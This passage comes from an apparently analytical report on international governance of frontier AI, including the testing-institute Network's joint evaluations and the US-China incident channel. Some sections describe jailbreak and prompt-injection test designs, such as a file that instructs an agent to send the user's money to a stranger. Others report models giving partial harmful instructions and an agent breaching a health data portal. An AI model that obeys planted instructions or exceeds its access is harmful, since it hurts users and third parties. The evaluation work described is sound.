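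The nuclear system also took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Belfield notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT did not make inspections a general duty until 1970. If the Call for Control were the equivalent of Eisenhower's speech, an AI agency on the same schedule would open in 2030, and treaty-based inspections would start around the end of 2042.

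Belfield draws from this history the more hopeful lesson that an agency can start with modest powers and gain more as states come to trust it. The IAEA now has 178 members. Starting small may be the right way to build a similar body for AI, but the IAEA had more time to grow. A reactor takes years to build, while an AI developer can release several models in a year.

Critics also say that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield disagrees, citing assessments that credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. North Korea's case supports both sides. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that the country's account of its plutonium was wrong, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council the next year. But the Council could not make North Korea stop its weapons program, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

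### Lighter models: climate science and aviation

The Call's signatories could get some of what they want without inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates four jobs that proposals for a single agency often combine: building scientific consensus, setting standards and possibly monitoring compliance with them, spreading access to the technology, and conducting joint safety research. A government might support one of these without accepting the rest.

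The UN already has a scientific body for AI, the AI Panel, which is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. Governments approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to reject the findings later. This approval also takes time, and the IPCC's main assessments have come out five to nine years apart. The AI Panel needs no such approval and can publish a brief within months. But a government that dislikes the brief can easily ignore it, because it never agreed to the text.

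The climate example also shows what a framework convention like the one Balakrishnan suggested might achieve. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later, but it set no binding limits on each country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set such limits for richer countries, and it took effect only in 2005. Most states could likewise sign an AI convention quickly because it postpones the hard question of what a developer may not do.

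The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a possible model for standards. Governments founded it under a 1944 convention, and its elected council of member states adopts technical rules and can update them without a new treaty. A country that does not follow an international standard has to notify the others. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation but leaves them to inspect individual airlines. Belfield notes that an AI organisation on this model would certify jurisdictions, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor companies and data centres directly.

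This model is much easier to accept because no foreign official has to enter a laboratory. For example, ICAO-style auditors could check whether the European AI Office has enough staff and uses its powers. They would find less to audit in the United States, where CAISI tests models only if developers volunteer them. An audit could confirm this weakness, but fixing it would be up to the United States.

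### What a universal body would add

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he joined the Call because AI risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, considered what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She wanted the developer to be accountable and governments to be able to cut off a model they had bought. Barbados alone would struggle to get either from an American company.

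Perhaps the most practical reason for a universal body is that countries could share incident reports through it. The Panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Suppose analysts need five similar failures to recognise a new fault, and 40 such failures happen in a year, spread evenly over 20 countries. Each country sees two and may dismiss both as accidents. An office that received all the reports would have five in about six and a half weeks.

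A universal body could also help countries that cannot test models themselves. The Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A test in English might therefore miss dangers that matter in Barbados or Kenya. Guterres has proposed a fund for this kind of work, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

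Finally, an international agency might be able to inspect sites that rival states would not open to each other. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's officials into their data centres, but both might accept inspectors who work for neither government.

Most of this does not require a universal agency. A group of willing governments could pool incident reports and pay for tests in African languages, and two rivals could create their own small inspectorate. But willing governments tend to have experts already, and they may not spend much on testing for countries that don't. The incident office would also work better with more members, since a fault might first appear in a country outside a smaller group.

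### Speed, vetoes, secrecy and capture

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the United States could already hold developers responsible under European legislation and existing laws against hacking. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, likewise argues that only networked, distributed cooperation can keep pace with AI, and would expand existing arrangements instead of centralising them.

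Supporters of a new institution can reply that the EU can enforce its law while diplomats negotiate, and that an agency can start work before it has all its powers. In Belfield's plan, government institutes first test models and share their methods. Governments then agree on common safeguards, and monitoring begins with simple checks on whether companies have published what they promised. Audits of data centres come last. The need for speed is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a treaty, but a weaker reason to oppose an office that collects incident reports.

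The veto is a harder problem because the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, could each block sanctions against themselves or a friendly country. They also disagree about the UN's role. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance framework based on consensus. But China did not sign the Call, and such a framework could still let one country hold up a rule it disliked.

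An agency could avoid some of these vetoes by having a board decide by majority vote, as the IAEA does. Members could also respond to a violation without the Security Council, for example by closing their markets to the developer, much as Macron proposes. Closing markets might work against a company that needs foreign customers, but neither that nor any voting rule would get inspectors into a country that refuses them.

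A developer might also fear that inspectors would leak its secrets, because international agencies recruit from many countries, including rivals. The IAEA has faced a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuge design is secret. It agreed on procedures that give inspectors limited, short-notice access to the centrifuge halls, and a state can reject individual inspectors. An AI agency could eventually use the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Until that is ready, one leak of a model's weights could make a leading state end its cooperation.

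A universal body might also come under the influence of the companies it is supposed to check. These companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and WAM (2026) reports that Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the Panel. The Panel could hardly work without them. An agency with inspectors would need stricter rules, such as the EU's checks on outside evaluators' ties to developers. Such rules would make the agency less dependent on the companies but leave it with fewer people to hire.

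Governments could cause a similar problem by giving the agency conflicting jobs. Belfield wants it to both promote and police frontier AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. But an agency that promises its members better access to AI may hesitate to report that a popular model is unsafe. The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Governments could likewise give the two jobs to separate bodies, but the one that inspects might then have trouble attracting members, since most governments that came to Geneva were there to ask for access.

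## What have networks and ad hoc coalitions done?

The UN can bring nearly every government together, but it employs nobody to test models. Most of the practical work between countries has happened in smaller groups. How much such a group can do depends largely on whether it has money and staff, whether it can access models, and whether members face consequences for breaking promises.

### The Network of testing institutes

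The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They took the new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in July 2026.

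The Network's best-known work is a series of three joint tests. For the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used public benchmarks on which the best models already scored near the maximum. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test together, so the scores mattered little.

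| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

### Why the same test gave different scores

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points.

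The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. A model that reasons step by step may write several paragraphs before it gives a number. If the scoring software looks for that number in the wrong place, or a length limit stops the model before it finishes, the answer counts as wrong. After the correction, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points.

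The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately asked the questions in different ways. The American team had the model reason step by step before answering and spent extra time writing detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and did not have the model reason first, though Singapore's team included four examples and Britain's included none.

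Instructions matter here partly because of how F1 works. It combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie". Two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3. Both expected words are there, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.8, even though the answer is correct. An instruction to write only the name would raise the score to 1 without making the model more capable.

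This would be a serious problem if a rule depended on the score. Suppose governments required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the institutes' scores differed as they did in the reading test. The model would need safeguards under the American institute's score but not under the British or Singaporean ones. The American approach is probably right for this kind of danger, because a determined criminal would also write the instructions carefully. But a test of how a product treats ordinary customers should use ordinary instructions.

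### What the institutes agreed

The institutes took two main lessons from the pilot. Evaluators should agree on their methods before they start, perhaps by registering them in advance, and they should report how a score changes with different instructions instead of giving a single number.

The Network later turned these lessons into broader advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed around the San Diego meeting. Evaluators should say what a test is for, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, and decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. They should also check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures.

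Members did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also did not settle how much detail evaluators should publish or how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone.

By the Seoul meeting, the Network had finished its first guidance document, which is for evaluators outside governments and AI companies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. Three members also wrote about open questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute suggested that an evaluator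 with little time or money should first work out which decision a test could change. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems. The Network plans further guidance, especially on AI agents.

Shared guidance is useful because a regulator in a third country has a much better chance of comparing two institutes' results if both follow it. Mutual recognition would require such comparisons.

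### Testing in ten languages

The second exercise, whose first results came out in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute gave two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Members translated over 6,000 prompts into nine languages, though some sets were incomplete. A third model judged the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its judgements.

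Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, the models warned that a request was harmful but then gave part of the harmful instructions. A check that looked only for a warning would miss this.

The automated judge also made mistakes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

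Vij and colleagues treat the safety results as indicative only. The results come from one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. The two models were also well behind the frontier by the time the full report appeared in January 2026.

### Testing agents

The Network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the first part, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes ran the tasks in English and eight other languages on two models, one closed and one with published weights.

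There were three kinds of task, each with its own rule for passing:

- *Harmful requests*, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- *Harmless requests with a hidden attack*. For example, a user asks the agent to read a file, and the file contains an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it carried out any of the attack, but also if it refused the user's request outright.
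- *Harmless requests that are easy to get wrong*, such as sending a document to someone who shares a name with another contact. The agent passed if it asked which person the user meant, or otherwise completed the task safely.

An agent that refused every request would do perfectly on the harmful ones and fail the rest. The agents' software tools were simulated, so no real money could move. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test less realistic.

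Two other models judged the agents' behaviour this time, but judging actions proved harder than judging answers. Adan and colleagues report that the models' judgements differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model. At 41%, that would be about 65 of the 158 tasks. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk. Until model judges improve, an institute that wants a trustworthy result in Kiswahili has to pay people to read transcripts, which limits how many models it can test.

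### Did the United States take part?

The United States helped lead the pilot. It seems to have played a very small part in the second exercise and did not join the third.

Neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the United States among the participants in the second exercise. Adan and colleagues record one American contribution, "input on cyber analysis", but rate the evidence for it as low. They found no American authors and no sign that the American institute ran any models. They record no American role in the third exercise, which matches both Seah and colleagues' list and the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

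The United States was still a member in July 2026, and the Network's guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. Other members can therefore use published American expertise. They have less chance to share code and find errors together with American teams, which is how the American, British and Singaporean teams fixed the mathematics scores in the pilot.

### Who ran the tests

The members that led each exercise ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. The others mostly translated prompts, checked judgements and wrote about their own languages. But Australia also ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, as did France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in the third.

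Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise and their accompanying tools, but Singapore ran the tasks. Adan and colleagues call this a *control gap*: a country can contribute a lot to an evaluation without being able to repeat it or choose what it measures. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in any of the exercises, so poverty alone does not explain the gap. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

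Adan and colleagues suggest giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. That would probably slow the exercises, but it might also improve them, because the people best able to notice that a judge misreads Kiswahili are in Kenya and had little control over the judge.

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026, 15 months after the third. The Network has moved towards written guidance, which costs less but gives members less practice working together.

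### The G7 code and the OECD's reports

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks before release, protecting models from theft and reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do.

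The code gave governments no way to tell whether a company followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research and sets policy guidelines, opened a reporting system to help with this. Companies all answer the same questions about how they manage risks, grouped under seven headings, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

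Companies are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. But participation is voluntary, companies write their own answers, and OECD staff don't visit laboratories to check the answers.

### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the same time.

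At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to set up what became the Network, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company can change its own limit. Several missed the deadline for publishing a framework, which was the next summit, and faced no penalty.

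That summit, in Paris in February 2025, showed how far the governments' positions had diverged. Sixty-one signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, backed a statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reports that neither the United States nor Britain signed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation, and President Macron replied that AI needed rules to advance.

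The hosts have also widened the summits' agenda beyond safety. Bletchley was a "Safety" summit, Paris an "Action" summit, and New Delhi, in February 2026, an "Impact" summit. The wider agenda gives countries that don't build frontier AI more reason to come, but it leaves less time for testing and verification. The summits have probably done the most good by starting work that continued after they ended, especially the institutes and the scientific report.

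### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron convened a smaller group of about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. Six states signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Security that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the companies that signed.

Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone sent leaders, and the United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but none of the four was among the first signatories. The EU had no official representative. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

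ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, gives the fullest account of the commitments:

- Signatories will develop a common framework for assessing risks, using the Network's work. It will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study whether to create a new international mechanism for this.
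- Developers will disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The repository may be the most practical of these. A country with no testing institute could look up what others had found, and the Network's guidance would help it judge how much to trust those findings. But if the signatories treat most findings about weapons as sensitive, the repository will contain little about the risks that worry governments most.

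More leaders signed over the next two weeks, but Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Even a sincere promise of access from the developers may meet objections from their own governments. Several of the companies are American, and the US government, which did not sign with them on the day, had already asked two of them to keep new models from UK AISI.

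### Britain's plan for the G20

At the same meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise and said he wanted AI near the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Libnanews reports that the British government wants to advance international standards and promote uses of AI in areas like medicine.

The G20's membership suits this better than the Paris Call's, because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so any member can block a sentence and the next presidency may drop the subject. Britain's best chance is probably something small that its own institute can support afterwards, such as a common incident-reporting form. In early December 2026 this was still a plan.

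### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). It is more formal than the other groups in this section because it has a founding agreement and a headquarters.

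The only full list of members seems to be in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an unlikely source, so the list needs some caution. It includes ten African countries, among them Kenya and South Africa, and twelve Asian ones, among them China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. The others are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia. No G7 country or EU member is on it.

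If the list is right, Kenya belongs to both the Chinese organisation and the Network, and Kenya and South Africa also backed the Nordic call for control of frontier models. These countries have therefore not simply sided with China. A government without frontier developers has good reason to join any initiative that might bring it training, computing power or a chance to be heard.

China has been generous with AI training. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xinhua is Chinese state media, so it had an interest in quoting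 him.

The reports of the organisation's founding mention no testing programme and no right to inspect a developer. The organisation could still help with verification if China let it test Chinese models before release, since foreigners can otherwise test those models only once they are public. There is no sign that China has offered this access.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after President Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The American side calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. China confirmed both the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Its foreign ministry said of the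 name only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The United States and China announced the incident channel without a starting date. InfoCom noted that they also had not explained which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel first requires each government to have rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. He says the two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they need technical staff to handle the warnings.

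Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company has to notice and tell the US government, where an official has to recognise that the incident is serious enough to pass on. If the company has no duty to report, US officials may learn of the attack from Chinese officials who are already wondering whether it was deliberate. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

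Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings and might reveal a pattern sooner, but a rival would also learn something about the sender's models from each warning.

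A channel between two countries does not help other countries. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, but it would have no right to a warning through the American-Chinese channel.

In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be new and valuable, but the channel was not yet working in mid-November. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, though he thought talks could still build some confidence.

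### Money, access and consequences

| Group | Money and staff | Access to models | If a member breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Each institute's own | Mostly models that anyone can use | Nothing |
| Hiroshima process | OECD staff publish the reports | None; companies describe themselves | Nothing beyond bad publicity |
| Summits | The host's, for one event | Promises by companies | Nothing beyond bad publicity |
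| Paris Call | None announced | Promised to qualified independent experts | Nothing yet; Macron wants to restrict market access |
| British G20 plan | British officials and UK AISI | None | Not decided |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Headquarters in Shanghai; budget unclear | None announced | No penalty announced |
| US-China dialogue | Government officials | None; each side chooses what to share | The other side may stop cooperating |

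The Network has the most skilled people, but they work for national governments. Britain can coordinate, but it cannot tell Canada's institute to run a test or pay Kenya's to run one. This also lets a government change its contribution without telling anyone, as the United States appears to have done between the first and third exercises.

None of the bodies in the table can demand access to models. The Network avoided this problem by testing mostly publicly available models, which was sensible for learning about methods. But none of its three exercises appears to have included a frontier model before release, when the results could affect whether the developer releases it. Individual members have done such tests, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but Network membership did not entitle the other nine to see the model or the full results.

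These arrangements are weakest at imposing consequences for broken commitments. The US-China channel may partly enforce itself, because a country that hides an incident risks a crisis and may not get a warning when it needs one. This works only if both countries expect to need warnings. In the other groups, a company that breaks a promise loses some reputation, and only if someone notices.

Macron's idea of making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access would change this, but he probably could not do it alone. He would have to persuade the rest of the EU, which shares a single market with France and already has the AI Act.

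## Is one central body better than many overlapping ones?

The UN, the European Union, ISO, the Network and several newer coalitions all work on frontier AI, and none has authority over the others. Governments have argued before about whether a single organisation would do better, over trade, seeds and the climate, and their experience suggests that the answer depends on the job. It helps to have several evaluators because they can catch each other's mistakes, but multiple rulebooks mostly create extra work, and occasionally a developer cannot obey all of them.

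### Who owns a plant's genes?

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) developed the idea of a regime complex in a study of who owns the genes in plants. Nobody owned them for most of history, but biotechnology made them valuable in the 20th century, and governments ended up with at least five sets of international rules about them. Farm, trade and environment officials negotiated in different places, and none of the agreements took precedence over the rest.

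Governments negotiated rules on plant genes in whichever forum they expected to favor them. Developing countries were strong in the UN's food agency, where governments declared in 1983 that plant genes were the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), because it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. Developing countries used the 1992 convention on biodiversity to claim a share of the profits, which partly undercut the patent rules. Raustiala and Victor call this *strategic inconsistency*, deliberately writing a rule that conflicts with another to force a new negotiation.

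The clashes took years to resolve. International gene banks had always given seeds to anyone who asked, but the 1992 convention let countries regulate access to their plants. The banks considered separating the samples they had collected before 1992 from later ones, but this was hardly practical because a modern crop can descend from dozens of strains. About a decade later, governments agreed on a treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a common pool, with companies paying part of their profits into a fund.

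Raustiala and Victor think that in such arrangements, governments usually adopt vague or conflicting rules, try to make them work in practice, and negotiate a new text only when that fails. Governments also have to build on existing agreements. AI governance already shows some of this, since the Paris Call relies on the Network's methods, and the Network's guidance builds on an American document.

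### Why the climate never got a single institution

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place international institutions on a continuum from a single body with comprehensive rules to a scatter of bodies with hardly any links, with regime complexes in between. In a 2010 draft of the article, they expect a single body only when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad subject, and they expect states whose interests differ to form smaller clubs with states that agree with them.

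Climate policy had a nearly universal UN convention, but also G20 agreements, World Bank funds and many deals between pairs of countries. One of the most useful agreements for the climate was the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The draft cites research that found it reduced warming gases more than the Kyoto Protocol did. The United States and China want different things from AI governance, so the theory predicts a regime complex there too, and so far the prediction looks right.

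Keohane and Victor argue that a good regime complex can be better than any comprehensive arrangement that governments would actually accept. A regime complex can adapt more easily, which is valuable when nobody knows which policies will work. They do not claim it will be good enough, and in 2011 they saw little reason to think the climate arrangements would cut emissions fast enough to meet the usual goals.

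Keohane and Victor's summary for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements (2010) gives six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- *Coherence*: the parts are compatible and support each other.
- *Accountability*: someone can hold members to a standard and punish a failure to meet it.
- *Effectiveness*: the rules are appropriate and members mostly follow them.
- *Determinacy*: the rules are clear enough for people to plan around.
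- *Sustainability*: it would take a large shock to destroy the arrangement.
- *Epistemic quality*: the rules fit the science and can change with it.

Keohane and Victor's "The Regime Complex for Climate Change" rates the climate arrangements low on all six of its criteria. AI governance would probably do best on epistemic quality, because it has a UN scientific panel and institutes that publish their disagreements about testing. It would do badly on accountability outside the EU and on determinacy, or how clear the rules are, since governments have not agreed how much help an AI model can give with a biological weapon before it is too much.

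### The case for and against centralising AI governance

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply this kind of history to AI. They define centralisation as putting an issue under the authority of one umbrella body, and treat it as a matter of degree. They discuss six considerations, each with cases from older institutions.

**Political power** is an argument for a central body. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy had no comparable authority, and its treaties sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. In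 AI, if the European Commission demanded access to a model and the White House asked the developer to refuse, nobody could settle the dispute.

**Efficiency and participation** also favour centralisation. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call *treaty congestion*, in which each agreement brings its own meetings, travel and reports. Rich countries can afford these more easily than poor ones. In July 2026 alone, the UN's Global Dialogue, the Network and the founders of China's new organisation met in three different cities, and Kenya apparently had reason to attend all three meetings. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. A universal body would at least give those hundred states somewhere to speak.

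A central body can be slow to act and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. Companies may also find it easier to influence one organisation than many. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, but they also point out that powerful companies can afford to send people to every forum. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described something similar in ISO, where multinational companies put experts on several national committees.

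The record on speed in AI governance is mixed. The UN's scientific panel published its first report within a year of its creation, which is less time than ISO took to add generative AI to a list of definitions. The panel was quick partly because it has no binding powers. Governments would take much longer to negotiate a body with inspectors.

**Breadth versus depth** is a dilemma for any agreement, but especially for a central one, since it is hard to get both many members and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

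Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, provide data for a rough test in AI. They scored 15 AI institutions and agreements, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four open to every state scored between 1 and 3, while the EU AI Act scored 5 and the Council of Europe's treaty scored 4. A small membership doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies scored only 1. The scores measure organisation rather than strictness, so the OECD's AI principles scored 4 even though they are not binding.

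A smaller club can keep a reluctant power involved, but scholars disagree about how much this achieves. Cihon and colleagues cite a claim that an American-led partnership on clean technology in Asia helped climate policy by bypassing a deadlock at the UN. But Keohane and Victor say the United States never made full use of the partnership, partly because some US officials opposed any effort to limit warming.

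**Forum shopping** means taking a matter to whichever of several bodies is most likely to give the result you want. It can also mean leaving a body, creating a new one or playing several off against each other. Most successful examples involve the United States. It and other rich countries moved patent disputes away from a UN trade agency that favoured poorer countries. Weaker parties sometimes succeed too. Campaigners against landmines, for example, got their ban by leaving a stalled negotiation and starting another.

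AI governance showed early signs of forum shopping. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States blocked it at the G7, the talks moved to the OECD. Cihon and colleagues also noticed that leading AI companies joined the OECD's expert group but seemed less interested in UN meetings. China went further and created a new organisation. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe this as *competitive regime creation*, in which a dissatisfied state founds an institution to contest existing rules. They argue that no existing body combined the three features of China's organisation, which are membership for any state, no test of political values and a focus on development.

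**Policy coordination** could favour either a central body or several separate ones. A central body can prevent contradictory instructions, but separate organisations sometimes coordinate without one. Various trade agreements came together in the WTO, although this took decades, and the institutes in the Network have begun to agree on methods without anyone ordering them to. But European standards bodies could not simply adopt ISO's management standard for AI, because EU law required something different.

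Cihon and colleagues conclude that how institutions are designed matters more than how many there are. A good central body might be best, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation, because governments might be stuck with it and reluctant to try again. They suggest watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps. Cooperation on testing has increased since 2020, but large gaps remain, such as the unfinished incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

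### How a developer could shop for an evaluator

Suppose a developer needs a certificate that its model gives novices little help with biological weapons, and any of three government institutes can issue one. One institute writes careful instructions that bring out everything the model can do. The other two ask simple questions and get lower scores for dangerous knowledge, much as differing instructions changed the reading scores in the Network's first joint exercise. Without lying or bribing anyone, the developer can get a better result by choosing one of those two.

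States could do the same. A government that wants to protect a domestic developer might recognise certificates only from the most lenient institute. It might also insist that complaints about the developer's model go to an international body that can only discuss them.

Shopping for an easy certificate is mostly a future problem, because developers do not yet need a certificate in most places and can usually decline to be tested. It would become more tempting if governments made tests compulsory and accepted each other's results, since an easy certificate would then be valid in every participating country.

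### Fifty tests or five?

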